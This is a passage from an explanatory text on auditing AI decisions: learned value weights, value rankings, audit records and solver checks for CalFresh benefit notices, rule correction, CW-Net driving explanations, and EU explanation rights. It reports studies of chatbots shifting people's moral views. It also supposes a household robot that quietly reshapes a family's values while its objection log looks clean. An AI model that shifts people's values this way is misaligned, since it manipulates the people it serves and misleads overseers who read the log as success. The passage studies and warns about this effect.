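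The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting task, the agents weighed professionalism against saving lives at any cost. The program recovered their weights almost exactly and predicted which of two courses of action they would prefer more than 99 per cent of the time. The second task used part of Shanghai's road network. The table gives some of the results, with weights listed in the order sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

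| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, but the program gave sustainability about 15 per cent of the weight. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so the two values usually favour the same route. Apart from ties, the learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones. An explanation such as "you took this road partly because you care about the environment" would therefore be false, and no amount of further driving on this network would reveal the mistake. As with a wrongly grounded concept, the program can get the routes right and still give the wrong reason for them. To detect the mistake, it would need examples of choices where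 the route that saves fuel takes longer.

Real people would be harder to learn from than the simulated agents, which acted on their values alone, because a real driver may take a road out of habit. The method also assumes that everybody means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in a multicultural society, and that even within one workplace "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work.

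### Labels, numbers and disagreement

A value label alone does not explain a decision, because someone could attach one to any decision afterwards. In the smart home, for example, the argument for calling the police and the parents' argument against it both carry the label "health". A ranking of values explains more, provided that somebody fixed it before the decision and the program used it. An auditor can test whether the program used it by reversing the ranking and rerunning the case. If the clinic's system refuses the insurer whether privacy ranks first or last, privacy did not cause the refusal. The auditor can also apply the same ranking to other cases. A clinic that cites privacy when it refuses an insurer, but sells similar records to an advertiser, either has a different ranking from the one it displays or is not following it.

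These tests do not check how designers matched values to arguments. For example, a designer decided that calling the police on a teenager promotes health, and a reader should be able to question that decision too.

Numbers create a different problem, because a weight of 7 looks like a measurement. Baldi and colleagues describe a patient whose condition is 90 per cent severe and whose mental capacity is 80 per cent reduced, and report that an earlier system rates her risk at 95 per cent. Their later weighted example keeps the same severity and capacity but assumes a risk of 0.7. If the risk were 0.95, it would outweigh the 0.9 for her refusal, and the system would lean towards giving the medicine.

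The contractualist framework needs less precision because it uses only the order of the weights. Ana and Ben could call their reasons "strong" and "moderate" and get the same decision. A sum such as the route score needs much more precision, because doubling one number can change the result. But even an ordering requires Ana and Ben to mean the same thing by "strong", and some people call every inconvenience a serious violation. A designer can reduce this problem by describing each level with examples, such as "as bad as a stranger reading your diary".

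People also disagree about values themselves, and better information will not always resolve this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four, and that the minority writes an opinion giving its reasons. A trace could similarly state which ranking of values would have led to the opposite decision and who holds it. People who lost could then see that the system had taken their position into account and learn what they would have to change to win, though the disagreement would remain.

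Someone still has to decide whose values count. *Ethical AI through Neurosymbolic Methods*, a research project at LMU Munich, starts from the concern that a small group of technical experts and private companies usually sets the ethical guidelines for AI, and does so implicitly. It proposes written rules as an interface that more people can inspect and change.

Written rules can still favour some people. In the smart home, the manufacturer has its own norms, while the teenager is grouped with the family, whose norms come from the parents. The teenager's only argument isn't linked to a value, so the ranking could never have favoured them, although they have the most to lose. In 2018, Liao and colleagues also noted that a stakeholder who writes norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage. One remedy is to have everyone submit their norms before seeing the others'.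 Another is to include a separate set of norms for each person the decision could seriously harm.

### Systems that change people's values

All these methods treat people's values as a fixed standard for judging a system, but conversation with the system may change those values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological principles (duties and rules) and the other from utilitarian ones (overall well-being).

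In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that, they judged every dilemma alone again. A harmful act produced the best overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas. Comparing the two halves let the researchers score deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

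Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

The second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that talked to no chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67.

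Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been built to discuss, including abortion freedom, the death penalty and firearm restrictions. The researchers estimated that the rise in deontological inclination reduced agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. They suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules become warier of endorsing any change. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on support for any of the policies.

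The shift in moral judgements is better established than the effect on policy views. The policy estimates rest on the assumption that nothing else influenced both participants' moral inclinations and their policy views. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the effect may not have lasted. Even the two-week result may partly reflect memory, since participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. These chatbots also argued consistently for one side, which an ordinary assistant might not do.

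A household robot could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose it defends privacy whenever Ben asks about Ana, and after a year he lowers the weight he gives his own autonomy from 2 to 1. His reason then no longer passes the filter, and the log contains no objections to the robot's decisions. The robot would have changed the family's values, but a designer who measured success by the number of objections would conclude that it had learned them.

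Ben may have heard a good argument for changing his mind, but he has heard only one side. The robot could also present the best case for telling him, and the family could keep a dated copy of the weights each member gave before the robot arrived. If Ben later gives a lower weight, someone other than the robot should ask him why.

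## Using a trace to audit, contest and correct a decision

A public agency that uses software to decide who gets food benefits needs a fuller record than a family with a household robot. People who are refused benefits can appeal, judges and auditors have to review the agency's decisions, and engineers have to fix what went wrong.

### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo and colleagues divide auditing into three abilities and define each by a question:

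- Verification: can we guarantee mathematically that a property holds for every possible input?
- Traceability: can we reconstruct the causal chain that led to a decision?
- Correction: can we reliably change the system's behaviour without fully retraining it?

A system can have a log of its decisions, a proof of how it behaves, or rules that are easy to change without having the other two. A benefits system might log every step of every decision even though nobody has proved that it never refuses an eligible household. Engineers might prove that a collision-avoidance system always turns an aircraft when another comes within a set distance, but that proof would not explain why the aircraft turned left on a particular day. An agency might be able to change an income limit in a minute but have no record of which refusals used the old one.

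A test on 10,000 households covers only those households. Verification can cover every household, because a solver can prove that the rules never refuse anyone for excess income if their recorded income is at or below the limit. The proof applies only to recorded income, which may differ from what is on the payslip.

Guo and colleagues see a gap here in governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. These standards cover whether an organisation has procedures for managing risk, but not whether its software decided a given case correctly.

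### What an audit record has to contain

An audit record should let someone else rerun the decision and find the step they want to dispute. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a hearing decision that illustrates this. It concerns CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme. In June 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that his benefits would end because his income was too high. He worked part-time in a shop and also received unemployment benefit.

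The table shows what a full record of this decision could look like if a neuro-symbolic system had made it. The amounts and legal rules come from the real case. The network, its scores, the caseworker's correction and the abstention are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Copies of his payslip and of a payment report dated 11 June 2020 |
| Concepts and scores | Wage of $12 an hour (0.99); 41 hours a week (0.58); unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks (0.98); nobody over 60 or disabled (0.96) |
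| Rules and versions | Income limits for October 2019 to September 2020: $1,354 a month, or $2,082 for households in a special category; unemployment benefit counts as income |
| Overridden | A caseworker corrected the hours from 41 to 14 |
| Abstentions | The system could not establish whether the unemployment benefit would continue; the caseworker decided that it would |
| Inference steps | Wages: $12 × 14 × 2 × 2.167 = $728.11 a month. Benefit: $900 × 2.167 = $1,950.30. Total: $2,678.41, which is above both limits. He is therefore ineligible. |

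The county's actual notice gave only one reason, that his income exceeded the maximum for one person. He appealed, and at the hearing he accepted the figures but testified that he had been told his unemployment benefit would not count. From the record, he would have seen immediately that the decision depended on counting the benefit, because his wages alone were far below both limits. The judge upheld the county's decision because the state's rules do count unemployment benefit.

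The entry for abstentions could matter even more. State guidance lets counties count only income that a household can reasonably anticipate. If it had been uncertain whether the payments would continue, the county should have left them out, and he would have passed the income test. The outcome would then depend on a caseworker's judgement about future income, which does not appear in the arithmetic.

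The record must include the version of each rule because income limits change from year to year. It must also include the concept scores, because a score of 0.58 for "41 hours a week" is a sign that somebody should check the payslip.

### Testing a notice against the law

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system that tests whether the reason in a CalFresh notice is consistent with the law. Counties must send a notice whenever they approve, refuse, reduce or end benefits, and it is often the only justification the applicant sees. The system works in four steps:

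1. It builds an ontology, which here means a controlled vocabulary of the law's concepts and how they relate. The source is Division 63 of the state's policy manual, whose own headings supply the top level. A program extracts pairs of nouns and verbs, such as "gross income" and "exceeds", and merges terms whose similarity score is above 0.85.
2. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision of the manual into a logical rule, which the system stores with a citation.
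3. The same model translates the notice's reasoning into the same vocabulary. The system adds the facts of the case and the rules that the notice relies on.
4. A solver that can handle arithmetic as well as logic checks whether all these statements can be true together.

For the man in San Diego, the rule is:

gross income > limit for household size → not eligible

The notice relies on the same rule. His income was $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit the researchers used. The solver returned "satisfiable", meaning that the notice and the decision are consistent with the law. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver returned "unsatisfiable". It also returned an unsatisfiable core, a small set of statements that cannot all be true, which identified the provision on income limits.

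The full test used 50 appeals from the state's public registry, ten in each of five categories. The researchers ran each case once with the original decision and once with the decision reversed, for a total of 100 runs. The solver's verdict was right in about 98 per cent of them. The table also gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well the system identified the relevant provision in the reversed cases.

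| Category | Correct verdicts | F1 for the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the cores consistently included the expected provision. If they did so in every income case, an F1 score of 0.51 means that roughly two thirds of the provisions the system named were not the expected one. A lawyer would still have a short list to read, but the list alone would not identify the right provision.

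### What the CalFresh test cannot detect

The researchers conclude that their method reveals legal violations even when an explanation looks reasonable to a human reader. Their experiment does not establish this, because they made every faulty case by reversing the decision, which produces obvious errors such as approving a man's benefits because his income is too high. Real mistakes are subtler, such as using last year's income limit or overlooking an exemption. The registry also records how each appeal ended, so the researchers could run a harder test by checking whether the solver rejects the notices that judges overturned.

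The solver checks only for consistency, so it could miss one kind of real mistake. Suppose a county ends a woman's benefits for excess income when she earns $1,000 a month and the limit is $1,354. The rule applies only to people above the limit, so "not eligible" contradicts none of the formulas shown for the San Diego case, and the solver would return "satisfiable". Engineers could prevent this by adding the notice's claim that her income exceeds the limit, which contradicts the $1,000 figure. They could also have the solver check whether the refusal follows from the law and the facts, as the man's does and hers does not.

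The translated rule also omits an exception. According to the hearing decision, the gross income limits do not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. A notice that refused a 70-year-old because of her gross income would therefore be consistent with the rule. The same model translated both the manual and the notices, so the two translations could share a mistake.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law contains discretionary judgements that symbolic rules cannot fully capture, such as whether somebody can "reasonably anticipate" an income. They also caution that several cores can explain the same contradiction, so the provision the solver returns is not necessarily the one the county broke.

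The system examines the notice regardless of how the county reached its decision. It is therefore useful even to offices that use no AI, and agencies could run it before sending a notice. However, a notice can pass even if the reason it gives had no influence on the decision. If a fraud-detection model had flagged the man because of his address, and a clerk had then looked for a lawful ground to end his benefits, the solver would have approved the same notice, and only a record made during the decision could have revealed the flag.

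### Correcting a rule

Retraining a neural network to remove an error is expensive and, as Guo and colleagues note, can make it forget other things it had learned. Editing a rule avoids these problems but can change decisions in cases nobody was considering.

Suppose a simplified benefits system refuses anyone whose gross income is above $1,354 a month and approves everyone else. A 70-year-old with $1,500 a month appeals and wins because the limit does not apply to elderly people. An engineer adds this exception without knowing that the agency's manual also limits everybody's income after housing and medical costs to $1,100. Nobody had written that rule into the system, and few people had noticed the omission because the gross limit already refused most applicants with high incomes.

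| Applicant | Gross income | Income after costs | Correct decision | Original rule | With the exception | With the exception and the missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | $1,200 | $1,000 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Aged 30 | $1,500 | $1,050 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Aged 70 | $1,500 | $1,050 | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| Aged 70 | $6,000 | $5,200 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |

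The exception corrects the case that prompted it but gives food benefits to a pensioner with $6,000 a month. A regression test would catch this error. After every edit, the agency reruns a set of past cases and investigates any result that no longer matches the decision a person reviewed. Comparing the new results only with the old output would flag the first pensioner's correction as a fault.

Past cases reveal a side effect of a rule change only if they include someone it affects, and pensioners with $6,000 a month seldom apply for food benefits. A solver can instead search all possible households for one that the old rules refuse and the new rules approve. If the engineer asks for the highest income among such households, the solver will report that there is no maximum, and anyone who works at the agency would recognize this as an error in the new rules.

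Rerunning old cases with the right rules can also help people who never appealed. The agency can list every elderly applicant whom the old rule wrongly refused and offer them benefits. It may also find younger people whom it wrongly approved because the old rules lacked the limit on income after costs. Whether to take benefits away from someone who did nothing wrong is a separate decision, and the engineer should not make it by updating the software.

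Auditing, contesting and correcting a decision all depend on keeping the original inputs and on the network identifying concepts correctly. If the network misread the pensioner's age as 40, the new exception will not apply to her. If a reasoning shortcut has merged two concepts, editing a rule about one can change decisions about the other.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The best recent evidence comes from self-driving cars. In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the company Motional published *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* in *Nature*. They tested the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they insert into the middle of an existing neural planner. CW-Net predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist", displays them, and makes the last part of the planner use them to choose a path (MIT News, *System helps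 humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent, according to Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

In one demonstration, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the person supervising it assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net instead displayed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

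The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more careful. The researchers later found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist but that the experimental planner was not set up to use this information. It had planned unsafe paths, and a backup braking system had stopped the car each time. The concept scores did not explain the braking, which a different system caused, but they did show that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. A complete record would also have included the backup system's override.

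The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports two controlled studies. One tested online whether explanations helped nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts predict the car's behaviour. The other, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events. However, the larger study used recordings made while a person was driving, so its participants did not see the planner control a car. The researchers tested only one type of planner in a limited set of situations, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. It is still unknown whether the explanations would prevent crashes.

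People can also trust a system too much. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research in which non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. If the same is true of welfare decisions, an experienced welfare lawyer may get much more from a trace than the applicant does. An agency therefore can't assume that sending applicants a trace gives them a fair chance to object.

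None of these studies tested a trace with written rules. CW-Net has named concepts, but training determines how the planner uses them, so there is no rule to read or dispute. In the closest experiment, Vatsa and colleagues found that readable descriptions helped people review changes to access policy rules. They did not test whether people could find a misread fact in an individual decision.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether traces help people catch errors. Researchers could give caseworkers a set of benefit decisions, some correct and others with a misread payslip, a missing exception or a concept that doesn't mean what its name suggests. One group would see the full trace, another a one-sentence reason, and a third only the decision. The researchers would count the errors each group caught and the correct decisions it overturned. A trace might well help people find missing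 exceptions but make them less likely to question a misread payslip, because the reasoning that follows from it looks orderly.

### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what companies must explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

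The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation is required even when the system is complex, and it must be concise and easy to understand. People must also be able to learn which of their personal data the system used. The explanation's main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

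An agency would not meet this standard by sending the person only a full logical trace. The Court held that neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A rule layer suits this because a solver can calculate the change exactly. If European law had applied to the man in San Diego, the county could have told him: "We counted your wages and your unemployment benefit. Together they were $596.41 a month above the higher limit. Without the unemployment benefit, you would have passed the income test."

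The words "actually applied" also imply that an explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. It would not be faithful if it cited rules that were used only in training, as with semantic loss, or if it mentioned only consent when the "consent" score leaks information about a patient's illness.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An agency with a neuro-symbolic system could therefore prepare a short explanation for the person and the complete record for whoever reviews the case.

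*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

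A trace can supply the main elements of a decision if the decision followed from it. It can show the system's role only if the record also includes what people did with the output. The trace would be the same whether a caseworker checked the payslip or clicked "approve" after three seconds. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, an applicant would need to know whether anybody had checked the payslip.

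On the most natural reading of the amended AI Act, Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026 but will have little practical effect until 2 December 2027. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the earlier date as the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from the later date. Until then, someone whose benefits a caseworker ended on a system's recommendation may have no right to an explanation under either law, because the decision was not based solely on automated processing.
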